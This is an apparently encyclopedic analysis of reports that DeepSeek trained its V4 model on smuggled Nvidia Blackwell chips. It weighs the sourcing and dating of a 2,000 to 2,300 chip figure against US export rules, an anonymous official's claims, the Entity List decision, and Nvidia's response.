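# The report that DeepSeek used 2,000 to 2,300 smuggled Nvidia B100 and B200 GPUs

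## DeepSeek, Blackwell chips and the US export ban

On 10 December 2025 The Information, a US technology news site, first reported that the Chinese artificial intelligence company DeepSeek was training its next model on several thousand Nvidia Blackwell chips smuggled into China in breach of US export rules. In mid-December, PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) gave the narrower figure of 2,000 to 2,300 chips, all B100s and B200s, and included a denial by DeepSeek.

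The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer funded DeepSeek. By 2021, before Washington restricted such exports, the fund had collected 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, the type of processor on which companies train most large AI models, according to Bergen in *China's DeepSeek uses banned Nvidia chips for AI model*. DeepSeek became known for claiming to need far fewer. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company disclosed that it had trained V3, a large language model, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million by assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, so the famous figure excludes the price of the hardware. At the $25,000 to $35,000 per H800 that the research group Epoch AI estimates, the chips alone would have cost between $51 million and $72 million. DeepSeek's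 engineers repeated the count of 2,048 in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) and compared it with the tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in the clusters of Google, Meta, xAI and others.

Early in 2025, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, and investors sold Nvidia's shares heavily as they questioned whether AI needed so many chips. Many commentators took DeepSeek's V3 model as proof that the export controls had failed and that nobody needs huge numbers of advanced US chips to build a strong model. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the first claim had some merit and the second was wrong. If DeepSeek did build its next model on smuggled Blackwells, that is evidence against the claim that it needs few advanced chips and supports the complaint that chips are getting past the controls.

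### The Blackwell family

Blackwell is the generation of AI chips that Nvidia began shipping in late 2024. It followed Hopper, which includes the H100, H200 and H800. The B200 is the standard Blackwell chip, and the B100 is a slower version that uses less power. Glenn Lockwood, who publishes technical notes on data-centre hardware, describes the B100 as a 700-watt variant of the B200. An H100 also draws 700 watts, which helps explain why the server seller Exxact advertised a board of eight B100s as a drop-in upgrade for Hopper machines.

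The B300, or Blackwell Ultra, followed in mid-2025. It has about 50% more memory than the B200, and Nvidia rates it at 15 petaFLOPS for 4-bit arithmetic, compared with 10 for the B200 (a petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion calculations a second). But Nvidia lists identical speeds for servers built on the two chips in the 8-bit and 16-bit formats that developers mostly use for training. The GB200 and GB300 are modules that each join two Blackwell GPUs to one Grace processor, Nvidia's general-purpose chip.

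The cloud company Hyperstack reproduces Nvidia's launch specifications per GPU, in petaFLOPS:

| Number format | B100 | B200 | Each GPU in a GB200 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| 8-bit | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 16-bit | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

These numbers assume "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips zeros that software has arranged in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training seldom uses it. Without sparsity, every entry halves to what is called the "dense" speed. At 8 bits, the format in which DeepSeek did much of V3's training, a B100 then reaches 3.5 petaFLOPS and a B200 reaches 4.5. Nvidia's own documents are inconsistent about which 8-bit figure is dense. Its specification table for eight-GPU boards labels 72 petaFLOPS as dense, while Nvidia (2026), the datasheet for its DGX B200 server, gives 72 with sparsity and 36 without. The datasheet is almost certainly right, because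 both documents put the dense 4-bit speed of eight B200s at 72 petaFLOPS, and the chip runs 8-bit arithmetic at half its 4-bit rate.

Nvidia probably never sold the B100 in quantity. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024) reported that a shortage of packaging capacity at TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, had pushed Nvidia to put almost all its Blackwell supply into GB200 racks. It described the eight-GPU versions of the B100 and B200 as "effectively now being cancelled outside of some initial lower volumes". According to CRN's *Nvidia Delays Next-Gen Blackwell GPUs Due To Design Issues*, an Nvidia spokesperson would not address the reports directly and said only that production was on track to increase.

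That forecast was too pessimistic for the B200. By May 2025 TechInsights had removed one from an eight-GPU Supermicro server (*NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis*, 2025), and Nvidia still lists the product. There is no similar sign of recovery for the B100. The market researcher TrendForce had expected it to be a transitional product that later chips would replace, according to Evertiq's *Blackwell to account for over 80% of NVIDIA's high-end GPU shipments*. Epoch AI judges it "likely a low-volume product" and counts it together with the B200, and Nvidia's table of eight-GPU boards lists only the B300 and B200. So if PhoneArena's figure is right, most of the chips were probably B200s.

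Buyers get these chips inside servers, which come in two main formats. An eight-GPU server such as the HGX B200 is a single machine that companies like Supermicro and Dell build around an Nvidia board. Nvidia's own version, the DGX B200, draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts. A rack-scale system such as the GB200 NVL72 is a whole cabinet in which 72 GPUs and 36 Grace processors are linked to work as one unit. It needs liquid cooling and around 125 kilowatts, compared with the 12 to 20 that Patel and colleagues give as the norm for a rack in most data centres. Most Blackwell GPUs go into cabinets of this kind, but Patel and colleagues rated the eight-GPU server as good value for training runs on fewer than 5,000 GPUs. According to Tom's Hardware, smugglers are also said to prefer the eight-GPU server because it is smaller and easier to hide. The alleged 2,000 to 2,300 chips would fill 250 to 288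 such servers, or 28 to 32 cabinets.

### What the export rules forbid

The US Commerce Department controls these exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which decides who needs a licence and who gets one. In October 2022 the department restricted all advanced chips above certain technical limits, and Nvidia responded by making slower models for China, including the H800. A year later the department tightened the limits, which extended the ban to the H800. A Chinese company could therefore buy H800s lawfully until October 2023, but there was never a similar period for the B100 or B200.

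In August 2025 President Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell China a scaled-down Blackwell chip, then reversed himself and said the most advanced chips should stay with US companies, according to the Reuters text in ARY News' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. On 8 December 2025 he allowed sales to China of the H200, the strongest Hopper chip, with a 25% cut for the US government. The Information published its story two days later, but the H200 decision did not legalise the Blackwell chips in that story.

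BIS turned the H200 decision into a rule on 15 January 2026. It had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences, but would now consider them case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The rule's strict conditions include a limit on shipments of a chip to China and Macau, which may not exceed half of what the seller ships to US customers, and a requirement that the Chinese buyer screen out unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026).

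The rule also sets technical limits, and Blackwell chips are well above them. According to Compute Law Blog, a chip qualifies only if its "total processing performance" (TPP) is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is the chip's dense speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The B200's TPP is 36,000 (4,500 times 8), and the B100's is 28,000. The B200's bandwidth, about 8,000 gigabytes a second, is also over the limit.

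Few H200s reached China for most of the year. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that a senior Commerce official told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" so far. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries that Beijing approved, which went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Sales then rose quickly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter, but on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that it was no longer shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia chose to stop those shipments, but the US government has banned Blackwell sales to China throughout.

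### Smuggling and renting abroad

The allegation against DeepSeek concerns hardware that physically entered China. Moving a Blackwell server there without a licence breaks US law, regardless of the first buyer's paperwork. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes that reselling the server inside China does not break Chinese law, which is one reason an open market for such machines exists.

In December 2025, however, a Chinese company could rent Blackwells in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia, and train a model on them remotely. Epoch AI described this in April 2026 as "generally permitted", subject to limits on end use and checks against sanctions lists. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, complained that controls on physical exports do not cover remote access at all. The House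 passed his bill to change that.

Since November 2023, US rules have required a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even when the unit receiving them is in another country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that BIS restated this on 31 May 2026. Officials feared that Chinese firms had still bought Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*.

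A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 sharply reduced Chinese companies' freedom to rent advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies such chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China. About 330 B200s provide that much, so a rented cluster of the size that PhoneArena attributed to DeepSeek would be roughly five to seven times the threshold. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that permitted buyers will pass them on to forbidden ones.

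The rule's bearing on earlier rentals is open to dispute. BIS presents it as a way to stop companies from evading existing restrictions, and Morrison Foerster's lawyers call its assertions about the legal status of past deployments "contestable". This matters a great deal for DeepSeek because proof that a model was trained on Blackwell chips would not by itself prove smuggling, since the chips could have been running lawfully in another country. The export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens raised that possibility about Chinese models generally in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

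### Timeline

- 10 December 2025: The Information reports that DeepSeek is developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips.
- Mid-December 2025: PhoneArena publishes the figure of 2,000 to 2,300 B100 and B200 chips.
- 23 February 2026: Reuters reports a US official's statement that DeepSeek trained a model on Blackwell chips.
- 24 April 2026: DeepSeek releases its V4 models.
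- 12 November 2026: Researchers publish a study of hardware fingerprints, numerical traces in V4's published weights that match a type of chip.

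## Where the figure comes from and when it was published

PhoneArena presented the range of 2,000 to 2,300 chips as a detail from an article in The Information. It first wrote that The Information had "recently claimed" that DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. It then gave the range and the two models, B200 and B100, after the words "More specifically, the report alleges". The Information's report was the only one it had mentioned by that point.

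In the free opening of that article, The Information put the number at "several thousand", citing six people with knowledge of the matter. They said the chips had reached China in pieces, taken from servers first sent to countries allowed to buy them. The opening does not give the 2,000 to 2,300 range or specify B100s or B200s. The range may appear in the rest of the article, which is behind a paywall, but nobody has confirmed that publicly.

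The Information published the December story under a staff byline and cited six people, a high number for its coverage of DeepSeek. An August 2025 article on DeepSeek's decision to train some models on Huawei chips cited three, and a January 2026 article on the coming V4 model cited two. The two people in the January article had "direct knowledge of the plan", but the December story described its six only as having "knowledge of the matter". They could have been DeepSeek employees, dealers who handled the servers, or people who had heard about the chips from someone else. It is also unclear whether all six gave a number. One or two may have supplied "several thousand" while the others confirmed only that DeepSeek had the chips.

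The January article is some evidence of how well the outlet's sources knew DeepSeek's plans. The outlet correctly reported that the new model would be called V4, but it expected the launch "in the coming weeks", and DeepSeek released V4 fifteen weeks later.

DeepSeek had also linked its gap with leading models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro to a shortage of computing power for pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training. It did so in its 2 December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model, which Tom's Hardware cited, and said it planned to use more computing power. That makes a new cluster more likely, but it is not evidence of which chips were in it or how many.

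### How other outlets retold the story

Several outlets summarised the article within days, and some seem to have read all of it, because they gave details missing from the free opening. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) added that the servers had passed an inspection by the companies that develop such equipment before they were dismantled. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* added that the smugglers used eight-chip servers. According to The Asia Business Daily, DeepSeek had been obtaining Nvidia chips through indirect channels for two years. Blackwell chips had been shipping for only about one year by then, so DeepSeek must have obtained older chips this way too.

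None of these outlets gave the narrower range or mentioned the B100. *Nvidia Denies ‘Far-Fetched’ Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China’s DeepSeek* (Alleyne, 2025) also omitted both, and called the report "unverified". If only the opening of an article is free, the table covers only the opening.

| Source | Number of chips | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| The Information (free opening) | "several thousand" | Blackwell |
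| Bloomberg Law (free opening) | none | Blackwell |
| Tom's Hardware | "several thousand" | Blackwell; HGX B200 given as the server smugglers prefer |
| The Decoder | "thousands" | Blackwell, in eight-chip servers |
| The Asia Business Daily | "thousands" | Blackwell |
| Alleyne | none | Blackwell |
| PhoneArena | "several thousand", then 2,000 to 2,300 | Blackwell, then B200 and B100 |

The allegation in all of these accounts comes from The Information, so they do not corroborate one another. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet, took it indirectly, from Bloomberg and Tom's Hardware. Most of what the other outlets added was Nvidia's response.

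The retellings help show what the paid part of the article contains. Tom's Hardware and The Decoder both mention the preference for eight-GPU servers. The Decoder and The Asia Business Daily both connect the new model with sparse attention, a technique in which a model uses only selected parts of the preceding text, so long documents take less computation to process. All three place the first data centres in Southeast Asia. Details that appear in two or three retellings probably come from the full article, but the range appears in only one.

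Tom's Hardware quoted the phrase "several thousand" and compared two Nvidia server models by name, but it gave no narrower count. A hardware site would probably have printed the range if it had been in the article it summarized, so the omission is some evidence that the range wasn't there. It isn't conclusive, because the journalist may have left the number out, or the publisher may have added it after the first summaries appeared.

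The phrase "several thousand" also fits poorly, because a reporter who knew that DeepSeek had between 2,000 and 2,300 chips would probably have written "more than 2,000", which is just as short and more accurate. Both descriptions could be right if the range covered a single cluster or shipment within a larger total, but PhoneArena applied it to all the chips DeepSeek was using.

If the range did not come from the article, a writer may have mistaken the number of H800s used to train DeepSeek V3 for the number of smuggled chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which falls within the range, and Tom's Hardware repeated that number in its own account of the smuggling story. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain the upper figure of 2,300.

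The B200 is easier to explain than the B100. Tom's Hardware said that smugglers preferred the HGX B200, and although this was about the trade in general, a later writer could easily have applied it to DeepSeek's cluster. No other account of the story explains the B100, which Nvidia probably never sold in quantity. But Nvidia announced the two chips together, so a writer who looked up "Blackwell GPUs" would have found both.

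In November 2026, eleven months after PhoneArena's article, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* estimated that the cluster behind V4-Pro had 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells. It calculated that range from the size of the model and the amount of training data, so the similarity between the two figures doesn't indicate where PhoneArena found its number.

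### When PhoneArena published it

The wording of PhoneArena's article dates it to December 2025, although the figure has circulated with a date of March 2026. PhoneArena wrote that DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT "early this year" and, in the next sentence, called the company a big story "early in 2025", which means "this year" was 2025. It also wrote that President Trump had approved sales of the H200 to China "last week". Trump announced that decision on Monday 8 December, according to Fortune (2025), so the article was written the following week, between about 14 and 21 December.

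PhoneArena's other pages fit that date. A copy of PhoneArena's news listing from 13 December does not yet include the DeepSeek article. The site also gives each article a number, and the numbers seem to rise in order of publication:

- PhoneArena's *Gemini app now delivers an improved Google Maps response*, which was ten hours old in the 13 December listing, is number 176591.
- The DeepSeek article is number 176675.
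- PhoneArena's review of T-Mobile's year is number 176981. It gives the company's closing share price for 2025 and looks ahead to results due on 11 February 2026, so it appeared between the end of December and that day.

If the T-Mobile review came out on 31 December, the site was assigning about 21 numbers a day and would have reached the DeepSeek article on 16 or 17 December. If the review came out as late as 10 February, the same calculation gives about 26 December. This is only a rough check, because the numbers may not have risen at a steady rate, but both results are well before March.

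The March date probably comes from copies of the page saved on 19 and 24 March 2026, but a page can be saved months after it is published. Chip smuggling was also in the news that week because US prosecutors had just charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, so an old article on the subject could easily have been mistaken for a new one.

PhoneArena published its figure about ten weeks before the US official's statement that Reuters reported on 23 February 2026, so the figure cannot have come from the Reuters story. Misdating the article to March makes it look as if someone had later learned how many chips the official meant.

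A separate report from March 2026 could still exist, but there is no sign of one where it would be likely to show up. The Information's own list of its DeepSeek coverage has nothing between 9 January and 3 April. Members of Congress wrote two letters about chip smuggling to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that month, and neither gives a count for DeepSeek:

- Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga listed recent cases in a letter of 20 March that the U.S. Senate (2026) published. They gave a value of more than $4.6 billion for the Nvidia hardware that one Singapore company had imported. For DeepSeek they cited only the official's statement to Reuters.
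- Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren wrote on 23 March about the Supermicro charges and the B200s that the defendants had allegedly sold to China. Their letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, does not mention DeepSeek.

The following month Epoch AI compiled tables of smuggling cases from indictments and press investigations. The entries range from about 80,000 chips in the Supermicro case to six that a college student handled, and none is for DeepSeek. Its absence is weaker evidence than the letters, because Epoch AI listed cases mainly by smuggler or dealer, so chips that ended up at DeepSeek could be part of another entry.

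### What the six people support

The Information cited six anonymous sources for its claim that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips smuggled into China. The free part of the article includes no documents, but six sources are a serious basis for a news report.

PhoneArena is the only source for the range of 2,000 to 2,300 GPUs and for the mention of the B100. It is also the only source for a denial by DeepSeek, and it did not say where the denial came from. The Asia Business Daily noted that DeepSeek had not responded to The Information's request for comment, although the company could have spoken to someone else later.

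PhoneArena was careless with at least two other facts in the same article. It wrote that Nvidia had "added" a feature to verify where its chips are, while The Decoder, citing Reuters, described the feature as still in development. It also called the Ascend 910B the top Chinese-made AI chip, one sentence after mentioning Huawei's newer and faster 910C. These slips don't show that the range is wrong, but they are reasons not to rely on PhoneArena alone for an exact number.

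"Several thousand" is therefore the better-supported count, and it could mean a much larger cluster than PhoneArena's range. A cluster of 5,000 chips, for example, would be more than twice as large as PhoneArena reported.

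## The US official's account and how the report compares with it

On 23 February 2026, about eleven weeks after The Information's story, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell chips. The official, whom Reuters did not name, said the chips were probably clustered at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. According to the Reuters text in ARY News, the US government also believed that DeepSeek would remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. Reuters did not specify the indicators.

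The official would not say how the government had learned this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, and added only that US policy was "we're not shipping Blackwells to China". The statement came from one anonymous person who offered no evidence, though Reuters called it US government confirmation that DeepSeek had the chips. The Commerce Department did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

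The location is the most important detail the official added. Renting Blackwells abroad was generally lawful at the time, but it cannot explain chips in Inner Mongolia. If the official was right about the site, someone moved the chips into China without a licence. But the official was less certain about the site than about the chips, and said only that they were "likely" there.

### The case that DeepSeek used banned chips

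People who accept the allegation point first to DeepSeek's need for chips. Saif Khan, who directed technology and national security at the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that Chinese AI companies have a "massive shortfall" of domestically made chips. In its V3.2 paper of December 2025, DeepSeek blamed a lack of computing power for its gap with the leading models.

In 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get advanced US chips illegally, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). Summaries of The Information's article also place the data centres that first received the smuggled Blackwells in Southeast Asia. But the official described attempts, and the Reuters text does not say whether any succeeded or which chips DeepSeek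 was after.

By late February 2026, six anonymous people had told The Information about the smuggled Blackwells, and a US official had told Reuters which region of China they were probably in. No Chinese company has ever been able to import a Blackwell lawfully, so supporters of the allegation can call the chips' presence in China a violation without proving how they got there. This is a strong circumstantial case that DeepSeek had Blackwells, but it includes very little evidence of how many.

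### Distillation and the Huawei claim

The official also said that DeepSeek had probably relied on "distillation" of models from US companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Distillation means training a new model with the help of a stronger one. In its most common form, developers send the stronger model many prompts, collect its answers and train the new model to imitate them. Reuters described a different form, in which the stronger model rates the new model's answers. The developers can then train the new model to produce answers like those that scored well.

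Two of those companies had made similar allegations. Malay Mail notes that Anthropic said it had found a campaign by DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs to extract capabilities from its Claude models, and that OpenAI warned US lawmakers that DeepSeek was targeting its models too. Evidence of distillation is not evidence of smuggling, or vice versa. Distillation can let a company reach a given level of ability with less computing of its own, but the company still needs a large cluster to pre-train a big model.

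Two days later, Reuters added that, according to the official, DeepSeek planned to say publicly that it had trained the model on chips from Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. The article, *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* (2026), was mainly about which chipmakers had early access to V4. Two people familiar with the matter said DeepSeek had not given Nvidia or its US competitor AMD that access, although AI developers usually share a major model with chipmakers before release so that it runs efficiently on their hardware. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers got a head start of several weeks.

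That decision fits the official's claim that DeepSeek wanted to be associated with Huawei, but it is weak evidence of which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. The early access was for adapting V4 to run on each company's processors, which can be done regardless of the chips used for training. Reuters could not determine why DeepSeek left out the US companies. Ben Bajarin, chief executive of the research firm Creative Strategies, thought it was probably part of a Chinese government strategy to keep US hardware and models at a disadvantage in China.

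A claim by DeepSeek to have used Huawei chips could also be true. The Information reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had decided to train some models on them. DeepSeek could have used Blackwells for the main training run and Huawei chips for smaller models or later stages, and mentioned only the Huawei chips. Anyone checking the official's prediction would need to know which stage of the work DeepSeek was describing.

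### Point-by-point comparison

The table compares the December 2025 reports with the official's account. The December column combines the free opening of The Information's article, other outlets' summaries and PhoneArena's article.

| | December 2025 reports | US official, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 10 December (The Information); mid-December (PhoneArena) | 23 February, with the Huawei claim published on 25 February |
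| Source | Six people with knowledge of the matter | One senior administration official |
| Number of chips | "Several thousand" (The Information); 2,000 to 2,300 (PhoneArena) | None given |
| Chip type | Blackwell; PhoneArena specified B200 and B100 | Blackwell, with no model specified |
| Location | China, with no site named | Probably DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia |
| Route | Servers sent to permitted countries, dismantled and shipped to China in pieces | The official would not say |
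| Purpose | Developing DeepSeek's next major model | Training the model DeepSeek was about to release |

The accounts agree that DeepSeek had Blackwells and used them for its next large model, almost certainly V4, and they do not contradict each other. The locations are compatible: the chips' journey is said to have started in Southeast Asia, and the official thought it had ended in Inner Mongolia. The timing is also consistent, since DeepSeek was still developing the model in December and the official said in February that it had been trained on the chips.

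However, much of that agreement is loose. "Blackwell" covers everything from the B100 to the GB300, so the official's statement does not support PhoneArena's claim that the chips were B100s and B200s. A "cluster" can have a few hundred chips or tens of thousands. Neither the official nor The Information, in the free opening of its article, said whether DeepSeek trained the whole model on Blackwells or used them alongside its older Hopper chips.

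Reuters reported no number of chips from the official, so the official's statement does not confirm PhoneArena's figure of 2,000 to 2,300. The statement is equally compatible with that range, with 5,000 chips and with 20,000.

### Are the two accounts independent?

Two accounts that agree are much stronger evidence if they come from independent sources. Reuters mentioned The Information's earlier story in its article, so its reporters knew about the allegation, and the official almost certainly did too. The official may have had separate intelligence, such as satellite images or intercepted messages. But the government could also have spoken to the same dealers or employees as The Information, or the official could have repeated a press report that colleagues believed.

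The official mentioned Inner Mongolia, a plan to remove technical indicators and a plan to credit Huawei, none of which appear in the free opening of The Information's article or in other outlets' summaries. Unless those details were in the paid part of the article, the official had at least one other source. To know about the two plans, the government would need access to DeepSeek's communications or to someone inside the company. Otherwise, the official was passing on an analyst's guess as if it were information.

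The official's distillation claim resembles what OpenAI and Anthropic had already alleged, so the official may have relied on companies for part of the account. The Information's report may also have drawn on a government source, because it did not say who its six people were and one of them could have worked for the US government.

The official may also have had a reason to talk. Policymakers in Washington were arguing at the time about how many chips to sell to China, and Reuters expected the news to deepen their disagreement. The official declined to say how the news would affect a decision on whether DeepSeek could buy H200s. An opponent of those sales would have benefited from publicity about smuggled Blackwells, but there is no indication of which side this official was on.

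Reuters reported on 23 February that the model could come out as soon as the following week, but DeepSeek released V4 two months later, on 24 April. That error is minor and may have been Reuters' own estimate. The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical indicators that it had used the chips. In November, Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) covered research that found traces of Blackwell hardware in Chinese models, including V4, so if DeepSeek did try to remove the signs, it missed some.

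The official's account therefore raises the probability that DeepSeek trained on Blackwells inside China, though a fully separate second investigation would raise it more. The account barely changes the probability that PhoneArena's range is correct.

### How former officials read the news

Reuters asked two former National Security Council officials about the news, and both argued against selling H200s to China. One of them, Chris McGuire, said the news "shows why exporting any AI chips to China is so dangerous". The US planned to attach conditions to H200 sales, including a ban on using the chips to support the Chinese military. McGuire said nobody can expect China's leading AI companies to obey those conditions if they are "brazenly violating" the existing controls.

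Khan argued that if DeepSeek has to rely on smuggled chips, Chinese manufacturers are not making enough good ones, and that approving H200s would give Chinese developers "a lifeline". By contrast, Reuters reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that selling advanced chips to China discourages Huawei and other Chinese competitors from working harder to catch up with Nvidia and AMD.

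Neither McGuire nor Khan offered new evidence about DeepSeek's chips. Khan called the Blackwells "smuggled", although the official had refused to say how DeepSeek got them. Both men were defending a policy of the administration they had served in, which wrote the original chip controls in 2022.

Their conclusions also depend on things the official did not say. McGuire generalized from one company to "China's leading AI companies", which requires evidence about the others. Khan's point depends partly on scale, because a company that smuggles 2,000 chips has a smaller shortfall than one that smuggles 20,000. But his basic inference is sound if the allegation is true, because smuggling is expensive and risky, and a company with enough good domestic chips would have little reason to try it.

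### The Entity List decision

When the US government considers a foreign company a security risk, the Commerce Department can add it to its Entity List. Suppliers then need a licence to send the company US goods, software or technology, and Commerce usually refuses to grant one. A committee of officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which companies to add. The listing normally follows once they have agreed, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

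In June 2026, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that in 2025 the committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and other companies to the list, but that Commerce had not published the decision. More than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks were waiting to be added. Commerce had not added any companies since October 2025, a gap that Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called the longest in more than a decade.

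Commerce gives its reasons for a listing when it publishes the listing, so it has given no public grounds for listing DeepSeek. The closest thing to a stated case is the State Department official's claim to Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to get chips through shell companies. In a letter to Lutnick on 28 January 2026, the House Select Committee on China (2026) accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China through infrastructure tied to a Chinese military company, shaping its model's answers to fit Communist Party propaganda and censorship, and stealing intellectual property from US AI companies.

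The committee approved DeepSeek in 2025, before the official spoke to Reuters, and The Information's story appeared only three weeks before the end of that year. The approval was probably based on the older allegations about the military and the shell companies, so it shouldn't be counted as separate confirmation that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwells.

#### Why Commerce held off

Reuters' sources attributed the delay to Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who oversees BIS. They said he had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. BIS did not answer Reuters' questions about the delay or DeepSeek, but said it uses "many policy and enforcement tools", including the Entity List, every day. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, said trade policy was "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool".

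Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) links the bureau's slower work to heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown. These may account for licensing delays, but they poorly explain why the list stayed frozen for eight months after the committee had approved new names, since BIS wrote the H200 rule during the same period.

Trump later gave a similar political reason in another case. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce for failing to list Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials were investigating over possible chip smuggling. Trump defended Lutnick and said he had been careful not to upset China, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). His remark makes the account Reuters' sources gave in June more believable, though he was not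 talking about DeepSeek.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian responded to the June report by urging Washington to stop politicising trade and technology. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) also reported the view that the delay, if real, was a positive sign for US-China relations.

#### What a listing would change

A listing would do little to stop Blackwells being smuggled into China, since the smugglers are already evading a ban. It would probably mainly affect DeepSeek's access to the H200 and other products it might otherwise obtain lawfully. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS reviews H200 licence applications case by case, but it usually applies a presumption of refusal when the company is listed.

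A listing can also warn suppliers about a buyer they don't know. One of Reuters' sources said this was especially important for obscure companies, such as those that allegedly supplied parts for Russian drones. DeepSeek is one of the best-known AI companies in the world, so suppliers would learn little from the warning.

#### Where the decision stands

The Department of Homeland Security has also ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems. The order is dated 24 July 2026 but became public only in October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) notes that the order extends to other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology but exempts the agencies' national security systems.

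The order's stated concern was the risk to sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026). The order limits what US agencies may buy from DeepSeek but does not affect which chips DeepSeek may buy. China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and demanded that Washington withdraw it, according to China Daily's *China opposes US restrictions on DeepSeek* (2026).

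Commerce added seven companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, but DeepSeek was not one of them. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) names the companies, which are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Commerce cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, which means passing chips on to forbidden buyers. It did not say that any of them had done so. The department therefore does not need proof of smuggling to list a company, and its failure to list DeepSeek is not a sign that the evidence was too weak.

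Commerce was also under unusual pressure when it made the November listings. Days earlier, Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill that would have given it 30 days to decide on Megaspeed, according to ChinaTechNews. There is no public sign that Commerce has listed DeepSeek since then, so the committee's 2025 approval appears to be still awaiting publication as of early December 2026.

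## What Nvidia and DeepSeek say

Nvidia's first response to the smuggling story questioned the alleged method but did not deny that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips. In December 2025, a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the company had seen no substantiation of "phantom datacenters" and had received no tips about them. Smugglers allegedly set up these sites to pass inspection, then take them apart and send the servers to China. The spokesperson said such smuggling "seems far-fetched" but that Nvidia pursues every tip.

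That statement covers only one smuggling method, so it leaves open whether Blackwells reached DeepSeek some other way. It is also limited to what Nvidia had seen or heard. Smugglers who built a site to fool inspectors would have good reason to hide it from Nvidia, so a lack of tips is weak evidence that no such sites existed. Alleyne and PhoneArena contrasted the statement with a recent US case over $160 million worth of smuggled Hopper chips.

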